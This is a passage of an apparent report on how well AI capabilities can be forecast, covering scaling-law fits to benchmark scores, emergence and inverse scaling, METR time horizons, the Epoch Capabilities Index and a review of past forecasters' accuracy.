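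They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. In the first, scores fell as loss improved, which is called inverse scaling. In the second, scores changed direction as loss improved. In the third, scores improved overall but were too scattered for the trend to be of much use. The fourth showed no trend. In the fifth, which they call breakthrough tasks, scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

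The 39% figure measures how often one family of curves fits known scores, not how often forecasts succeed. As an estimate of forecasting success, it could be too high, since a curve that fits past scores may still extrapolate badly. It could also be too low, because the breakthrough tasks fit an S-shaped curve better than a straight line. However, it is hard to tell from the flat early part of an S-shaped curve where the climb will begin.

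Comparing models trained on different corpora also requires a common validation text on which to measure loss, and Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can reverse which corpus looks better. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the two groups fell on the same curve when the validation text came from C4. When it consisted of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which group looked better depended on which of the two validation texts was used.

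A likely reason is that RedPajama contains source code. As with OpenAI's test set, training on more code can lower loss on code without improving other abilities as much. A loss-to-score curve is therefore specific to the combination of training text, validation text and task.

Details of the test can matter just as much. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left another benchmark out of their analysis because a version of the testing software marked wrong answers as correct.

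### More accurate forecasts

Other studies report much smaller errors. Krajewski and colleagues carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. They fitted their curves to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct method had a mean relative error of 2.0%, which is one percentage point on a score of 50%. Two versions of the two-step method had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. (A separate breakdown by benchmark gives the direct method a higher average of 4.7%, ranging from 0.55% on a science test to 13.4% on a programming test.)

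Hu and colleagues train a small neural network to extend the curves instead of using a fixed formula. The network takes a model's scores during the first 20% of a training run, together with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though only the logistic curves used the true losses from later in the run.

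About 90% of the improvement came from using the task's own earlier scores, and adding average loss to those scores did not help. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the network was off by 2.0 points. Logistic curves were off by 3.6, hardly better than the 3.9 from always predicting the average score in the training data. The network's 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of outcomes.

Worked solutions are a less resource-intensive source of task-specific information. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) show a model a solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and record how highly it ranks each successive token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the correct steps highly, so these measures can improve before the score does. The team used early checkpoints from one model's training to predict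 its scores after 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the new measures gave the best forecast on five of ten benchmarks, and on one of the others they missed by 6.9 points where the forecast from compute was almost exact.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what score is attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. The researchers used thousands of models that different developers had trained further after pretraining, and estimated the score that only 2% of models at each level of compute exceed. At $10^{24}$ operations, a little under twice Chinchilla's compute, the estimate is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

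They then fitted this upper boundary to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the boundary was within two points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, because developers were learning to get higher scores from the same pretraining compute. Including compute improved the predictions less than one might expect. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the share under the boundary was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

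### Why the studies disagree

These studies differ in what they hold fixed and in how far ahead they predict.

| Study | Models | Distance predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Several training corpora | None; fits to known scores | 18 of 46 tasks regular |
| Krajewski and colleagues | One training recipe | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0% relative error |
| Hu and colleagues | New runs, some with new designs | From the first fifth of a run to its end | 1.99 points |
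| Patel and colleagues | One training run | 18 times the training | 2.4 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Many developers' recipes | Next period, same range of compute | Within 2 points on four of six benchmarks |

Keeping the training recipe fixed removes much of the irregularity in task scores. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed regular curves, but scores in mathematics and programming stayed near chance. The first set's curves would have badly mispredicted the second set's scores in those subjects. Hu and colleagues found that logistic curves had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

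The two studies also use different tasks. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks and fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too erratic. They report that extrapolation is reliable only above a level of compute that varies by task. The models may not have reached that level on some of the flat or trendless tasks in the larger collection. If so, the two studies are compatible, but Krajewski and colleagues' results are of little help in predicting when an ability that no current model has will appear.

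The last difference is how far ahead the forecasts reach. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of at least 10,000 in compute, while none of the forecasts in the table covers more than a factor of 18. They therefore don't show that scores are as predictable as loss over equally long distances. There is good support for the weaker conclusion that many scores are predictable over short distances under a fixed recipe. Lourie, Hu and Cho all worked on the neural network study as well, which attributes earlier failures more to overly rigid formulas than to the tasks themselves.

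### Using one score to predict another

A forecaster can also use other developers' models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any. The difficulty is that developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Their solution is to summarize each model $m$ by a short list of numbers $S_m$, computed from its scores on standard benchmarks, and to assume that

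$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

The first equation relates these abilities to compute, with constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ that differ for each model family $f$. The second relates the abilities to the error rate $E_m$ on a harder task, with constants that all families share. $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the logistic function, so error falls along an S-shaped curve as ability rises.

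The evidence strongly supported the assumption that a few numbers suffice. Among 77 pretrained models from 21 families, three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and one of them, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which take many actions. They also found that, with enough models to fill the gaps between sizes, several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth curves.

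Most of this evidence comes from existing models that were left out when fitting the curves, though the researchers also published their fitted curves in advance so that others could check them on later models. The agent prediction used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, so OpenAI would have had to predict those scores first to make the same forecast before training.

### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

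A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it assigns a higher probability to the correct option than to any of the others. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that this comparison with the other options makes multiple-choice scores hard to predict.

They followed the calculation step by step. A model first gives the right option a probability among all possible continuations, $p(\text{right})$. The tester then divides by the total probability of the listed options:

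$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

Finally, the model scores 1 on the question if the right option has the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, since each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option. The probability of the right option therefore isn't always enough to determine whether the model answers correctly.

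Scaling up a model can lower its score even while it assigns more probability to the right answer. For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.08. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 2.8 nats, but the larger model answers incorrectly.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect with five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the logarithm of the right option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the options reduced the share to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel shifts of probability between wrong options, because such a shift changes the score only if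 one of those options was competing with the right answer.

The probabilities of wrong options also tend to rise with compute, so one could in principle forecast them too. But for a given probability of the right option, they vary by several orders of magnitude. A forecast of a gain on a multiple-choice test is therefore partly a forecast of errors, because the gain depends on how much probability the model will give each wrong option.

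### Emergence

The best-known argument that scores are unpredictable concerns emergence. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise. Their examples come from several companies' models, all now several generations old.

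| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written intermediate steps | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
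| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

The last example shows how such a curve can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute.

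Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always appears at the same model size, since better data or training can make it appear in smaller models. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' list and notes that harmful abilities might also appear unexpectedly.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the sharp rises come from the researchers' choice of metric. Many of the tests used exact match, which gives credit only if every token of an answer is correct. If errors are independent, the chances multiply, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-step task, so a model that gets each token right with probability $p$ gets a ten-token answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

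| Success per token | Loss per token (nats) | Ten-token answer fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

Loss halves at each step from 0.8 to 0.95, the steady progress a power law would produce, while the score climbs from 11% to 60%. Many tests are also small, which makes the early part look even flatter. On a test with 100 questions, a model at 0.6 would score zero more than half the time, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish it from a model at 0.5.

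When the three researchers switched to metrics that gave partial credit, much of the suddenness of the gains disappeared. In addition problems, larger models got gradually more digits of the answer right, according to Quanta Magazine.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their emergent tasks, loss on the correct answer was improving in small models whose scores had not moved. But they called the metric an incomplete explanation for sudden rises in score, because these also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. The later work on multiple-choice tests weakens this objection. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right option the highest probability, so a gradual change in probabilities can also change these scores suddenly.

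A smoother metric does not always measure the ability people care about. For example, the sum of 4,618 and 3,274 is 7,892. An answer of 1,892 has three of the four digits right but is off by 6,000, while 7,901 has only one digit right but is off by 9. Neither is much use to someone who needs correct sums. Forecasting how often answers are fully correct requires converting the smooth metric back into exact accuracy, which magnifies forecasting errors. If a forecaster expects a per-token success rate of 0.95 and the model reaches 0.93, the score on ten-token answers is 48% instead of the predicted 60%.

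### Jumps that remain

Some sudden improvements remain sudden when the metric changes. By Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's own count, about 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, still had sharp jumps after the change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models under continuous measures.

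Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models trained with the same corpus, tokenizer and network design scored about the same at equal loss, whatever their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until loss fell below a threshold, then began to improve, even when measured with continuous metrics. A developer who knows the threshold could use a scaling law for loss to predict when a model will cross it, but usually learns the threshold only after some model has crossed it.

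In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation involving chance. Every training run starts from random parameter values and uses the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Most scaling studies train only one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks solving most of the 40-digit problems and others very few. As the networks grew, the share in the successful group increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size.

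A simple formula describes the average score at size $N$:

$$\bar{Q}(N) = \pi(N)\,s(N) + \big(1 - \pi(N)\big)\,f(N)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a run succeeds, and $s$ and $f$ are the average scores of successful and failed runs. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%, and that $\pi$ is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 at three model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 9% to 36% to 72%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size might see 0%, 0% and 90%, and another might see 0%, 90% and 90%.

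The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss, so the metric alone did not create them. There was also a real threshold, since networks with fewer than three layers never learned to solve the longer problems and the successful group appeared abruptly at three layers. That was well below the depth at which most runs succeeded, so someone looking at single runs would probably have overestimated the smallest size capable of the task.

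To test larger models without training them in full, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. They repeated this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near 0% on MMLU because they failed to answer in the required format, and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large scored about 25% or higher in every run. The losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who forecast that loss perfectly still could not have predicted which group a model would fall into. The researchers found a similar split on a grammar task whose test sentences differed from the training data.

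All of these models are small, and resetting a few layers is only a rough substitute for training from scratch. Nobody knows whether the leading companies' largest models also split into groups, because nobody can afford to train one hundreds of times. If they do, the best possible forecast for some abilities is a probability of success and a likely score if the run succeeds. A developer who trains a single large model could check such forecasts only by collecting many of them across different abilities.

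The dispute has thus moved away from whether the jumps are real or illusory, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. The metric explains many jumps. To predict the others, a forecaster needs to know either a threshold or the odds of success, and small models that all fail provide little evidence about either.

### Inverse scaling

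Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. This matters especially for predicting failures, because anyone who assumes that more compute raises scores will predict a gain where scores fall.

Scores on a task can fall and then rise again as models get larger, for example when models learn a pattern that leads to the wrong answer before they learn when not to follow it. A test might require a model to copy a famous line in which one word has been changed. A small model that doesn't know the line could copy it correctly, while a larger one that knows the line could restore the original word. A still larger model may know the line and also follow the instruction.

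Hu and colleagues note that performance on some tasks first declines with scale and later recovers, giving a U-shaped curve. A forecaster who extended the decline would have predicted that larger models would do worse, when in fact they improved. The opposite mistake is also possible, since scores that have risen so far may begin to fall.

Random variation can produce the same shape. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges in which making the networks wider lowered their average accuracy, although making them deeper raised it. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better. As an invented example, suppose failed runs score zero. If the share of successful runs goes from 60% to 40% and then to 90%, while their accuracy goes from 70% to 80% and then to 85%, the average goes from 42% to 32% and then to about 77%.

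More flexible formulas can describe a change of direction. Krajewski and colleagues tested one that joins two power laws with a smooth bend. On their benchmarks it predicted about as well as the simple power law, with an average relative error of 5.0% against 4.7%. But its extra constants have to be estimated from data, and if all the known models lie on one side of a bend, the data contain almost no information about where the bend is or which way the curve will turn.

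## Gains from better algorithms, and the record of forecasters

The most accurate forecasts of task scores hold the training recipe fixed. Developers keep changing their recipes, though, so anyone who wants to know what models will do two years from now also has to predict how much better the recipes will get. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, and they measure it by the fall in the compute needed for a given result. If an old recipe needs $C_{\text{old}}$ operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs $C_{\text{new}}$, the gain is

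$$G = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

A gain of 10 means that the new recipe reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute.

### Data and model improvements

Patel and Han tried to separate the gains due to data from those due to models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published model recipe (the network design and training method). The recipes range from the one for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest dataset has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest draws on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a classifier trained to recognize text that improves a model. They trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets, then tested them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

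With a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two are multiplied, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Multiplying them seems reasonable because neither gain depended much on the other. Adding separate effects for the data and the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

The budget was about one 59,000th of Chinchilla's, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect different results at larger scales. Much research on models has gone into making huge training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Small runs don't have these problems, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of such work. Careful filtering of data may also help small models more, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. In a very large run, strict filtering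 leaves so little text that the model has to train on it many times, which works worse than using a larger, messier dataset. Both effects suggest that the experiment overstates data's share of the gains in the largest models. The experiment also covered only public pretraining recipes and did not test synthetic data, which is text generated by models to train other models.

Some algorithms may be useful only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if much algorithmic progress comes from such algorithms, progress could slow sharply once training compute stops growing. An average of 1.9-fold a year would then be a poor guide to a period with less growth in compute, even if it was correct for the past.

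Forecasters have generally predicted an average rate like this one rather than particular advances. The closest to an exception is probably the writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before answering, and software that lets models act as agents would all keep producing progress through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judges that this has held up so far. But all four already existed in 2025. Predicting what a new algorithm will do requires describing it in some detail, which is already much of the work of inventing it.

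### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

The change of recipe that did most to upset forecasts was large-scale reinforcement learning. It hardly affects pretraining loss, so a scaling law for loss can't predict its benefits. A forecaster can instead plot the share of tasks a model completes, $R$, against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $C$. Since $R$ can't exceed 100%, an S-shaped curve is a natural choice:

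$$R(C) = \frac{A}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model gets halfway to it, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. The two invented curves below both have $B = 1$.

| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 60%, $C_{\text{mid}} = 100$ | 0.6% | 5.5% | 30% | 55% |
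| Ceiling of 90%, $C_{\text{mid}} = 150$ | 0.6% | 5.6% | 36% | 78% |

A developer who had spent only 10 units could not tell the curves apart, because random variation in the scores would be much larger than a tenth of a point. METR avoids fitting S-shaped curves to its own data for the same reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings.

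### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR collects software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, pays skilled people to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve for the probability $P$ that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. One way to write this curve is

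$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour. A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and not how long a model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people do.

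METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that set a new record, and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time. In January 2026, METR replaced its 170 tasks with a set of 228 that has more long tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results from the two sets.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
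|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A forecast depends heavily on the period used to estimate the doubling time. Starting from a horizon of five hours, the doubling times in the last column give horizons of about 18, 35 and 86 hours a year later. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. GPT-5's measured horizon is 55% longer on the new tasks than on the old ones, while that of one version of GPT-4 is 57% shorter, which by itself makes progress between them look faster.

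In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

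The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so few tasks were left to show where it would fail. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

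Two reanalyses suggest that the general trend is more trustworthy than any one horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. (One untested possibility, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, could still affect the doubling time.)

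In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's assumption of a steady relation between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve showed that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of 60, so part of the rapid growth in those years may come from the mix of tasks. The mix can't be the whole explanation, because growth was also rapid above that range. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

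### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover mostly software, while Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. A plain average would not work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks, some much harder than others. Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different exams, and they solve it with item response theory. In one common version, model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

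$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all these numbers together puts every model on one scale, even if no two took the same tests. Epoch AI builds its index on this idea and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

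In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up on the Capabilities Index, METR's horizon and two indices of its own, one for mathematics and one for WeirdML, an unusual programming test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, predicted the next six months, and repeated this as the record grew. It found strong evidence of a speed-up on all but WeirdML. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, and one for other models. Epoch AI reports that on the Capabilities Index, the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the best others gained 6.

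A separate analysis by Epoch AI instead fits a line with a bend and finds a 90% speed-up on the index in April 2024 and a 40% speed-up in METR's horizon in October 2024. The April date is before the first reasoning models came out in September, but those models could still explain the speed-up. If scores jump, a line that can bend but not jump will often fit best when it starts to climb before the jump.

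Epoch AI tested each curve on later data, but it chose to separate reasoning models from non-reasoning ones after people knew that the distinction mattered. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit a curve to.

WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like this, which may be why progress on WeirdML did not speed up. However, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have gone undetected. The measures on which progress did speed up all consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and so provide a reward for training.

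In 2026, the index has risen at close to its usual pace, even though pretraining loss fell faster than before. The best score rose from 155.07 in December 2025 to 162.48 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year.

### Speed-ups at different companies

The trend in the best score can hide what happens within each company. Each developer's progress may have sped up once, when it adopted reasoning training, with the dates differing between developers. The index scores around each company's first strong reasoning model fit this interpretation.

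| Company | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024: 128.8 | o1, December 2024: 142.7 | 13.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 141.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro, February 2025: 135.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025: 144.6 | 9.0 |

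If this is right, an accelerating curve fitted to the best scores will overestimate progress once the last company has made its jump, because it extrapolates from a one-time change as if it would continue.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's broader estimate as a roughly twofold speed-up over the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

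Epoch AI's public scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 a year from then to Claude Fable 5. The best score across all companies did not speed up in the same way, because Anthropic started about three points behind OpenAI and ended slightly ahead. This is a good reason to forecast companies separately. But Anthropic's gains sped up twice, in early 2025 and again after October, so assuming one speed-up per company is too simple.

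The shape of the second speed-up is also unclear. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and suspects a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone does not fit the data, but a jump with a moderate change of slope fits well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

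Forecasts of further progress depend on what caused the recent speed-up. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of it, in which case better models could speed up progress further. Davidson notes that some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Such gains can continue only while the new method still has room to grow.

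### How the forecasters did

Todd's October 2026 review compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
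|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
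| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | \$90 billion (superforecasters) | \$100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. Todd did better on the time horizon, predicting six hours with a range of about five to nine, and that forecast seemed on track in October. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

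This record warrants caution because Todd chose which forecasts to review and scored some of Todd's own. The results are also related. One unexpected improvement in reinforcement learning could have raised the mathematics score, the programming score and the time horizon together, so the table shows something closer to one or two surprises than five. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside Todd's stated ranges and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred, but five forecasts are too few to check how reliable the ranges are.

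The forecasters' largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

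A researcher whose median date was 2054 may still have given 2026 some small chance. Forecasts stated as probabilities are easier to score. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. The Brier score, a common measure of error for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the Navier–Stokes result counts as a yes, Todd's forecast scores $(1 - 0.07)^2 \approx 0.86$, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A single event can't show that 7% was unreasonable, since things with a 7% chance do happen. But Todd calls the estimate woefully off and attributes the mistake to expecting a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and unsolved ones.

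### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by estimating the pace of real progress on each measure as a share of the predicted pace. They put the overall figure at about 65% in February 2026 and revised it to about 75% in July. The February figure is a mean over categories of predictions. The mean over individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%.

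Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing errors in real software, was much slower than in the scenario. The best score was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. In a separate survey, forecasters expected 88% by the end of the year, and the best score was 81%. OpenAI reached a valuation of \$500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario, but its revenue of about \$20 billion a year slightly exceeded the predicted \$18 billion.

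For time horizons, the score depends on which prediction is graded. Horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. A forecaster who wants a fair score has to specify exactly what is predicted, as well as the date.

Another scenario that proved too fast involved reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR used at the time. METR first estimated a horizon above eight hours in February 2026, so the scenario was about six months early.

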